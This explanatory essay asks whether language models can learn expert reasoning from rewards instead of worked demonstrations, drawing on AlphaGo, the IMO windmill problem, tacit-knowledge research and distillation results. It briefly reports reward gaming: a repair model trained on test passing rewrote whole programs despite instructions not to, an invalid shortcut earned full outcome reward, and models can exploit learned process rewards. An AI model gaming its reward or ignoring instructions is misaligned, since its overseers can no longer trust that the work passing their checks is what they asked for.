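# Can language models learn expert reasoning from training signals instead of demonstrations?

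## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to write text, including the kinds of solutions, programs and plans that people otherwise get from experts. Its developers can teach it to reason by giving it demonstrations, which are written examples of reasoning for it to reproduce. They can also let it write its own reasoning and then give it a training signal, which is any feedback that changes the model without showing it the reasoning to write. Such signals include a check of the final answer, a mark for a good step, and a comparison with what an expert did. Experts publish many results but few records of how they reached them, so demonstrations of expert reasoning are scarce. Researchers disagree about how far training signals can replace demonstrations.

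Bernhard Riemann's *On the Number of Prime Numbers less than a Given Quantity* (1859) shows what a finished piece of expert work can leave out. The manuscript is six pages long, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 Manuscript* traces two independent proofs from 1896 to its ideas. In it, Riemann writes that the roots of a certain function are very probably all real, a claim now called the Riemann hypothesis. He says he would like a proof but has put the search aside "after some fleeting futile attempts", which he does not describe. Some of his other private work survived. In 1932 Carl Ludwig Siegel published a formula for calculating the zeta function, the paper's central object, which he had found in Riemann's unpublished manuscripts from the 1850s. Training a model on the published paper exposes it to neither the formula nor the failed attempts. Similarly, an engineer's finished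 drawing gives the thickness of a bracket but doesn't record that a thinner version cracked.

So the question is whether a language model can acquire the thinking behind expert results when its training supplies feedback and no written examples of that thinking. People who ask this may want to know any of three things:

1. Can the model reach the answers that experts reach? Anyone with an answer key can test this.
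2. Does the model reason as experts do, trying what they would try and giving up where they would give up? A test needs a record of expert thinking to compare with, which is the very thing in short supply.
3. Does the model reason in a way that no text showed it? A tester has to know what the training text contained and what the model could already do before the signals arrived. Both are hard to establish.

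The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used faulty programs from coding competitions, each with a human-written repair and a set of tests. A model trained to reproduce the human repairs made small, human-looking edits that often failed the tests. A copy trained only on whether its repair passed was right more often, but it tended to rewrite the program from scratch despite instructions not to. The researchers then multiplied the test result by a second score, from a model that learned to distinguish human repairs from machine ones. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. However, the human repairs came without notes on how the programmers had found them, so the comparison covers only the finished repairs, and two programmers can reach the same one-line fix by quite different reasoning.

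### How developers train a language model

Training starts with text prediction, or pretraining. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The quick brown", training nudges up the probability of "fox". In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the aim is to maximise, on average over a huge collection of texts,

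$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes a base model as rich in knowledge and nearly useless at applying it on request.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same token-by-token prediction as pretraining, but with a much smaller set of texts that show the wanted behaviour, such as problems with worked solutions. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining and sets the format in which it uses them.

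Reinforcement learning does not use a target text. The model writes an attempt, which is one complete piece of reasoning with an answer. A person or program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected reward over the model's own output, $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_\theta}[R(a)]$, where $a$ is an attempt and $R(a)$ is its score. When the score comes from an automatic check, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

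Since the model now learns from its own attempts, what it can learn depends heavily on what those attempts contain. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is more hopeful, and credits the method of the Chinese lab DeepSeek with letting models "evolve reasoning skills autonomously" from a base model. Both can be true if new skills develop from steps that the base model already takes occasionally. Much of the dispute is about how much a model can learn this way.

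### One fraction and the feedback on it

A chain-of-thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One line of division is enough to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms, but the chain-of-thought matters more on harder problems. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebraic expression that simplifies to 1. Strong models of the time never got it right when they answered immediately, but they did far better on such problems when instructed to think step by step.

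Here are three attempts a model might make at the fraction:

| Chain-of-thought | Answer | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4 | 1/4 | 1 | Every step passes |
| Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom | 1/4 | 1 | The step fails |
| Divide top and bottom by 16: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 3 | 1/3 | 0 | The last division fails, the rest passes |

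A correct division written out by a teacher would be a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce it token by token. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. It needs a verifier, meaning a program, model or person that decides whether an answer or a step is right. Here the verifier only has to compare the answer with 1/4, so crossing out the sixes in 16/64 earns the full reward, even though the same trick would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2.

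A process reward scores the individual steps. It penalises the crossing-out and shows where the attempt that ended in 1/3 went wrong, while the outcome reward shows only that the attempt failed. However, *VeriGate* (2026) explains that outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the verifier is trustworthy, whereas process rewards typically come from a learned model, which may be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit. An ordinary program could check each step of this division, but few steps in an expert's work are that easy to check.

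### The unwritten reasoning as a hidden variable

Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the reasoning between them. The probability that a model answers $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

For each piece of reasoning the model might write, the formula multiplies the chance of writing it by the chance of then giving the answer $y$, and adds up the results. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to treat the chain-of-thought as a hidden variable, a quantity that shapes the data without appearing in it.

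Suppose a model asked to simplify 16/64 divides correctly 50% of the time, invalidly crosses out the sixes 20% of the time, and wrongly answers 1/3 the other 30%. Its chance of answering 1/4 is $0.5\times1+0.2\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$. Given only that the answer is correct, the probability that the model divided correctly is $0.5/0.7$, or about 71%, and the probability that it crossed out the sixes is about 29%. Training methods differ in how much information they use about the model's steps and answer.

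- With demonstrations, the data contain $x$, $z$ and $y$. Training raises the probability of the teacher's own $z$, and the crossing-out gains nothing.
- With answers alone, the data contain $x$ and $y$. Training raises $\log p(y\mid x)$, the logarithm of the whole sum. Phan and colleagues derive what this does: each piece of reasoning gets a push in proportion to its probability given the right answer. The proper division gets 71% of the push and the crossing-out gets 29%.
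- With a score, the data need only contain $x$, because the model supplies $z$ and $y$ itself. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected score is 0.7, the same sum as before, so on a single problem this training pushes in the same direction as training on the answer. A process reward would change the direction, since the crossing-out would lose marks.

The formula gives credit to any reasoning that ends in the right answer, and it has no term for how an expert reasoned. If the model's reasoning does resemble an expert's, the resemblance must have another source, most plausibly $p(z\mid x)$, the habits of reasoning that the model learned from human text before training on the signals began.

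Nobody can add up every possible piece of reasoning, so Phan and colleagues sampled. For each question, their method stores one piece of reasoning, has the model write a new one, and replaces the stored one if the new one reaches the right answer. In tests that included GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the method outperformed even supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that people had written. This is direct evidence that training on answers can work better than training on demonstrations, at least on problems the model already solves some of the time. The model needs $1/p(y\mid x)$ tries on average to produce a new success, which is between one and two for the fraction question and a million for a problem it solves once in a million tries. Questions for which the method has found no successful reasoning contribute nothing to the update.

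According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), generating reasoning $z$ before the answer is useful when the steps from problem to reasoning and from reasoning to answer are each easier to model than going directly from problem to answer.

There is also a complication about what counts as $z$. A published proof already consists of several steps, and it is tempting to treat those steps as the reasoning. Xiang and colleagues put the hidden variable earlier. On their account, unrecorded thoughts come first, and the written steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$ come out of them together with the answer:

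$$x\to z_1\to\dots\to z_K\to(s_1,\dots,s_n,y).$$

The written steps for a fraction problem are roughly how anyone would find the answer, so the difference hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for a hard proof, because the whole written proof is part of what we observe, along with $y$. A model that learns to reproduce textbook proofs is learning from long answers that leave out the thinking behind them.

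### The precedent from Go

The best-known case of a machine learning without human examples comes from Go, a two-player board game, though Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began from human play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict human experts' moves, which it did 57.0% of the time. Game records contain the players' moves but not their thoughts, so even this first stage copied actions but not reasoning. A second network started as a copy of the first and learned by playing against earlier versions of itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then beat the first network in more than 80% of their games.

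However, the full program also searched ahead through possible moves, and in that search the weaker network, which imitated people, worked better than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers presumed this was because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, unlike its predecessor, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started a network from random settings and had it play 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human moves. The self-taught player was beating that network within 24 hours of training, even though it was worse at predicting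 what human experts would play. Its play still overlapped with theirs. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and only later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late.

In Go, then, a training signal alone was enough to reach and surpass expert results, with play that no game record had shown. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems". The word "structured" matters because the designers gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, so that it could simulate the result of any sequence of moves, and an exact way to score a finished game. They also programmed the search procedure that looks ahead, and AlphaGo Zero learned the judgement that guides it. By contrast, a language model that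 reasons in text has to learn when to look ahead, when to check and when to back up.

A language model cannot realistically start from nothing. Two Go players making random moves still finish a game and one of them wins, so there is a training signal from the start, but random strings of tokens almost never form a correct proof. Developers therefore start from human text, which makes it hard to say that any later piece of reasoning was not demonstrated somewhere in that text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). This is an expectation rather than a measurement, but it describes a very different starting point from AlphaGo Zero's random play.

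Learning from training signals also requires a way to judge success, and some expert work has a usable check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mathematical answers, programs that run against tests, proof steps that go to a proof checker, and network plans that can be tried in a simulator. Much expert judgement falls outside such a list. Riemann set his search aside because a proof seemed unnecessary for his next objective. A proof checker could have graded any proof he found, but not his decision to move on. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality can depend on context or on much later consequences. Learned judges can score such work, but their scores are a proxy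 for the real goal, and the difference between the two matters more as a model is trained harder on the proxy.

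## What written records leave out of expert thinking

Unlike the written solution to an easy problem, a hard proof does not show how people solved it. Xiang and colleagues say this is because people explore, fail and back up while working on such a proof, and write it only once the whole of it is clear. A model that learns to reproduce the proof learns the order in which the steps are presented, which may have little to do with how people discovered them.

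### The windmill problem

Their example comes from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problem starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one point rotates clockwise about it until it touches another point. That point becomes the new pivot, and the line keeps rotating clockwise about it until it touches a further point, and so on forever. Contestants had to prove that, for some starting point and line, this "windmill" uses every point as a pivot infinitely often.

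The choice of starting line matters. If three points are at the corners of a triangle and a fourth is in the middle, a line that starts along one side can go from corner to corner forever without touching the middle point, while a line that starts through the middle point reaches all four.

Xiang and colleagues write that most contestants would have tried an approach based on the convex hull, or tools from graph theory, and that neither leads to a solution. The convex hull is the polygon that a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. The problem is easy when every point is a corner of the hull, so an obvious plan is to remove the outer points, solve the problem for those inside, and then put the outer points back.

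The solution they print fits in a few sentences. It starts by choosing a line that leaves roughly half of the other points on each side, although the problem never mentions halves. With 11 points, the full argument runs like this:

1. Start with a line through one point that has five points on its left and five on its right. Draw an arrow on the line so that "left" and "right" keep their meaning as it turns.
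2. These counts never change. As the line turns clockwise, its front half sweeps to the right and its back half to the left, so a point on the left can only meet the back half. That point becomes the pivot and leaves the left side. The old pivot is now ahead of it on the line, and drops to the left as the line turns on. The left side loses one point and gains one, and the same happens in mirror image on the right.
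3. After half a turn, the line is parallel to where it began and still has five points on each side. Only one line in that direction passes through a point of the set and splits the rest evenly, so the windmill is back on its starting line with the arrow reversed.
4. Every other point has therefore changed sides. A point can change sides only if the line touches it, so the line has used every point, and the motion now repeats.

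An even number of points needs a small adjustment. The second step comes from *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)* (Sanderson and Verma, 2019). The short solution in Xiang and colleagues' paper depends on this step without stating it.

The first step is a good idea because of the fourth. A balanced line is the natural place to start if you already know that you want every point to change sides during half a turn, but otherwise you have no reason to count points at all. Sanderson and Verma report that only 22 of the 563 contestants got full marks on the windmill problem, compared with 170 on another problem meant to be about as hard. Six contestants solved the last problem on the paper, and five of them did not solve the windmill problem. The proof needs no advanced mathematics, so a lack of background knowledge can't explain the low scores.

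For a language model, the trouble is in the first line. With that line, $s_1$, in place of the answer and the unrecorded thinking as $z$, the earlier sum over hidden reasoning becomes

$$p(s_1\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(s_1\mid x,z).$$

Given the right $z$, which includes the discovery that the counts stay constant, "choose a balanced line" is easy to predict. Without it, the model has to do the equivalent of the whole search inside its network before it writes a word. Xiang and colleagues describe the process behind such a proof as not running from left to right. Their point is that, although the probability of any text can be broken down word by word from the left, the early words may take an arbitrarily large amount of computation to predict, and a model does only a limited amount per token. Writing out a chain-of-thought solved this for school algebra. They propose that hard problems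 need a longer text, which they call Meta-CoT, that also includes the exploration, the checking and the dead ends.

Early evidence comes from contest problems. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, beat the ordinary models of the time, and the gap mostly widened as the problems got harder. The ordinary models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones. This fits the argument that written solutions leave out part of an expert's thinking, but o1 also differed from those models in its training, so the comparison doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the gap.

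### A record of the dead ends

Xiang and colleagues also say that the internet has plenty of copies of the windmill solution but "little to no discussion" of how the convex-hull and graph arguments fail. At least one good counterexample is a public blog thread that the mathematician Terence Tao started on July 19, 2011. He posted the problem, asked people who had seen a solution not to reveal it, and invited everyone else to share even half-formed ideas. Tao noted afterwards that the commenters solved it in 74 minutes (*Minipolymath3 project*, 2011).

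Someone mentioned the convex hull within eight minutes. One person proposed peeling off the layers, and another later objected that the line switches between layers seemingly arbitrarily, which makes the process hard to follow. Somebody else thought the middle point of a triangle was unreachable because they had pictured a half-line from the pivot instead of a full line, and two people corrected them four minutes later. Others turned the problem into a graph, with each change of pivot leading to the next, but this left out the geometry that the proof needs. One counterexample was a rule that swaps the same two points back and forth, which satisfies the abstract description but never reaches a third point.

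After 27 minutes, an anonymous commenter asked whether one can always find a line that splits the points almost equally. Someone replied, "That is surely true. How could this help us?" Twenty minutes later, someone noticed that the number of points on each side seemed to stay constant. The complete argument appeared at minute 74. Five minutes after that, the person who had asked how the line could help posted the same argument, having missed the first one.

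The first line of the published proof looked useless to a capable person who saw it without the ending, as Xiang and colleagues would predict. But the thread also contains much of what they say is missing. In *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics*, Pease and Martin (2018) describe such projects as a working record of mathematics "complete with mistakes, deadends and unfinished work". They also mention MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, which had over 90,000 conversations. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) sorted 174 comments from the windmill thread by main activity and found that examples and counterexamples played a key role throughout, from understanding the problem to clarifying explanations.

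Even this record is incomplete, because nobody wrote down what happened in the 27 minutes between noticing the constant counts and posting the proof. Sanderson and Verma suggest a route in which a solver draws small cases, notices that a line which starts in the middle seems to stay there, and then makes "middle" exact by counting points. Their route is plausible and useful to a student, but they wrote it knowing the answer.

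### What people can report about their own thinking

Asking experts what they were thinking may not fill the gaps in written records because, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". For example, you can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to say how. Researchers now use the term "tacit knowledge" for what a skilled person can do or recognise but has not put, or cannot put, into words.

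Polanyi noted that a witness who couldn't describe a face could often assemble it from a police collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witness chose the pictures that matched, but still couldn't explain how they had matched them. This is encouraging for training language models, because an expert who can't describe good work may still be able to recognise it, and recognition is enough to produce a training signal.

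People asked for their reasons can give wrong ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which 52 people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the experimenters suggested that position had influenced the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

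Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to expert problem-solving. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hard solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. One of them, a psychology professor, recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees, so a demonstration written from that person's memory would omit the hint.

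K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports depends heavily on how they are asked. On their account, people can say what they are attending to while they work. When asked later why they did something, they often need information they never attended to, so they fill in a plausible cause. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended having people think aloud during the task without explaining themselves.

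*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a later review by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best, tested whether thinking aloud disturbs the thinking. Across 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, its effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved their performance. Thinking aloud is therefore a better record of how people normally think, since a person who is explaining is doing a somewhat different task. The record is still incomplete, because steps that once needed attention become automatic with practice, and on Ericsson and Simon's theory an expert then has no thoughts about them to voice.

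Researchers have used cognitive task analysis to measure how much surgeons leave out when they teach. In this style of interview, the interviewer takes an expert through a task and probes for each action, decision and cue. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the throat that opens an airway. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared transcripts of their teaching with a list of steps, drawn up with the help of such interviews with three other surgeons.

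| What the experts left out while teaching | Average share | Steps omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 71% | 10 of 14 |
| Actions | 51% | 14 of 27 |
| Decisions | 73% | 3.6 of 5 |

The experts described how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, they recalled 44% of all the steps unaided and 66% with prompting, which still left out about a third.

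The study covered three surgeons and one short procedure, and its figure for decisions rests on a list of five. It measured what the surgeons said, and a trainee in the room could have seen some of the unspoken steps. But the list also came from what surgeons could say, so any step that none of them mentioned is missing from both the list and the percentages. I would not apply the 73% to mathematics or engineering. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the surgeons were trying to teach and had good reason to be complete, yet they still left out most of the decisions.

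### Why knowledge stays unwritten

Experts could write down some of what they leave out, but not all of it. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten because people keep secrets, assume that everybody knows, or don't realise that a detail matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early high-voltage laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential. Text can convey this kind of knowledge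 fully, and the laser detail was eventually written down.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, but reading them won't teach anyone to ride. This kind of knowledge matters a good deal to a surgeon but very little to someone proving a theorem.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living and talking within the group. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, partly because of its style, the unfamiliar journal and an argument they considered long out of date. Collins and Thorne hold that such judgements come mostly from conversation in small groups of experts, which language models can't join. Text may contain traces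 of the judgements, such as which papers physicists cite, but on this view it can't replace membership of the group.

### Does unwritten mean unlearnable?

Grammar is the clearest reason to think that models can learn rules the text doesn't state. Most people can't state the rules they follow when they speak, yet models learn those rules from sentences that follow them. The text has to contain the effects of a rule, in enough variety to distinguish it from other rules.

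Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in a precise sense due to the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies sets three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs share a pattern of meaning, one common mechanism inside the system handles them all. A system that had memorised each answer separately would fail this condition.
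- Syntactic structure: inputs with related meanings share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in every context. Budding replies that the representations need not be identical. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in a numerical space, and that closeness can be enough.

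As evidence, Budding cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who located where a model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed it to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions also changed, and its description of a walk to the tower included passing the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one answer. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

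Budding's conclusion, even if right, is about how a model stores knowledge, and the location of the Eiffel Tower is a widely recorded fact. An expert's hidden reasoning is a harder case. Budding discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection that many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour. The two routes from 16/64 to 1/4 were a small example of this, and varied examples help to tell such rules apart. Similarly, researchers in the stockings experiment found the effect of position by comparing choices, although no shopper could have told them about it. Data on what people do can therefore reveal influences that their explanations leave out, so some methods train models on [reasoning reconstructed from expert actions](#).

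Collins and Thorne take the opposing side, arguing that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more about the problems that models used to get wrong. Their test case is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to improve the odds of winning a car. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version set after an apocalypse, and all 20 recommended switching. In all ten of the human answers they kept, people considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

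The contrast is weak evidence about tacit knowledge because many books say that goats give milk, so the models failed to use something written. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes". One of their own observations is counterevidence. ChatGPT once failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors, but later passed. Collins then invented a variant with opaque doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered it perfectly. Online discussion of glass doors doesn't obviously explain this, and Collins and Thorne call it a puzzle.

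No model was asked to judge the fringe physics paper. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test, in which several models were asked to write up a supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for the detector's search. But the models weren't asked to check the result, and both problems follow from published physics. The models may have known the facts but lacked the insiders' habit of asking whether a result is possible.

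This is why it helps to separate knowledge that nobody has written down from knowledge that is written down but rare. The windmill's dead ends are rare, appearing in one blog thread among many copies of the finished proof. The general habits behind them are much more common. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* found people testing small cases and looking for counterexamples in that thread, and people do the same throughout the public record. If a model has picked up such habits, training signals can strengthen them, even if the model seldom uses them. The model can also rediscover the particular dead ends by drawing four points and trying them.

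A model may be able to work out some unwritten knowledge, but not all of it. A model that knew enough about inductance, the electrical property that stopped the laser from working with a long lead, might have worked out where to mount the capacitor before anyone published it. But reasoning alone won't recover the result of an unreported experiment on a new material. Somebody has to repeat the experiment or find the notebook that recorded it.

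## Learning by copying worked reasoning

Suppose somebody does write the reasoning down. The most direct way to teach it is supervised fine-tuning. For a problem $x$ and a demonstration $y_1,\dots,y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The penalty for each token is small if the model gave the demonstrator's choice a high probability (0.01 for 99%) and larger if the probability was low (1.6 for 20%). During this training, the model always predicts the next token from the demonstrator's text, never from its own.

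In the line "Divide top and bottom by 16: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4", the only real decision is the first "16". The rest is routine arithmetic, and training always gives the model that first "16" before it predicts what follows. The loss doesn't distinguish decisions from routine tokens, so a model can lower it a long way by learning to finish divisions that someone else chose.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a puzzle that isolates this problem. Several paths lead out from a central point, and only one ends at the goal. The model is given a shuffled list of connections and has to write out the path to the goal. Every step after the first is easy, since only one connection leads onward from each point, but the first step requires knowing where each path ends.

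The researchers trained models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until they reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new puzzles of the same kind, the models chose the first step roughly at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. They then followed the chosen path almost flawlessly, whether or not it led to the goal. With five paths of five steps each, such a model predicts 84% of the steps correctly when it is given the correct preceding steps, but solves only 20% of the puzzles.

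The puzzle is easy in reverse, because only one connection leads back from each point. When the researchers trained models to write the path from the goal to the start, even models with no earlier training learned it. The forward version left out some thinking that comes before the first step, much like the windmill proof that opens with a balanced line. These were small models trained on a single puzzle, so the experiment shows that copying can fail this way but not how often it does in large models.

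Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, found another flaw by treating the loss as a hidden reward. The slope of $-\log p$ is $-1/p$, so the same small change in probability affects the loss 100 times as much for a token the model gave a probability of 1% as for one it was sure of. They cancelled this effect by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which improved results in maths and programming. But an expert's key idea is often the least predictable part of the text, so this change could also weaken what the model learns from the most valuable part of a demonstration.

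### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and never corrects an error, a 100-step solution has no errors with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 200 steps, the probability falls to 13%.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed such compounding errors for any learner that copies an expert's actions. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert encountered, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the total cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1. Their bound is

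$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps left after a mistake, when the learner may face situations the expert never showed and get every step wrong. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 extra errors. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.1.

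The bound describes the worst case, in which the learner reaches states missing from the demonstrations. Training on finished solutions makes this likely. Textbooks leave out mistakes such as "64 ÷ 16 = 3", so a model that learns from them never sees anyone notice and fix one. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in each situation it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. If the expert could recover from any one slip with at most $u$ additional loss, the learner's extra loss falls to roughly $uT\epsilon$. For mathematics, this would mean paying experts to read a model's failed proofs and continue from the middle of them.

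Later theory is kinder to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied the logarithmic loss that language models use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the learner's shortfall is at most on the order of

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of behaviours the learner could adopt, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. However, the proof assumes that the expert's own behaviour is among those the learner could adopt. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines what happens without that assumption, and finds a limit on how far any efficient algorithm can stop errors from growing with length.

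A written proof without the thinking behind it, like the windmill proof, probably belongs in this harder case.

### Buying thoughts and copying ChatGPT

The Visible Thoughts Project, run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), an AI safety organisation, offered $20,000 for each of ten interactive stories, and $1 million for a further hundred, if the writers recorded their thoughts while writing. In the sample, the hero hears a shout at a magical academy. The writer decides in the notes that a fire mage has just found a zombie, and that the hero's roommate will recognise the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes the mage isn't about to set the academy on fire. The format also had a special bracket for thoughts in which the writer noticed that the story was stuck and backed up.

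MIRI mainly wanted models whose thinking people could inspect and change, though it thought the stories might also become more coherent. It estimated that writing a hundred stories would take 20 author-years. It shut the project down in May 2024. Expert engineers or mathematicians would be harder to recruit than storytellers, and their thoughts would be harder to write down.

Copying another model is much cheaper. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the copies did no better than their base models, and more data of the same kind didn't help. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one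 copy wrote a confident introduction, a tidy list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

Copying worked much better when it was limited to one kind of factual question. About 6,000 examples brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on those questions. Starting from a larger base model also helped more than training on more conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should build better base models instead of copying proprietary ones.

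### Demonstrations from reasoning models

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, became far more effective once those outputs included long written reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its R1 model, which it had trained largely by reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a 30-question contest for strong US school students. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

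Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested which part of the demonstrations does the work. They took about 20,000 maths problems and had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write long reasoning followed by a neat solution. They kept only texts with correct answers. Then they trained copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B, on different versions of the data:

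| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Long reasoning and neat solution | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same neat solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Long reasoning about a number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

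The second and third rows come closest to testing directly how much the exploration missing from finished solutions matters. They use the same problems and final solutions, and removing the exploration eliminates almost all of the gain on AIME. The human-written solutions are a less fair comparison because many were terse or skipped steps.

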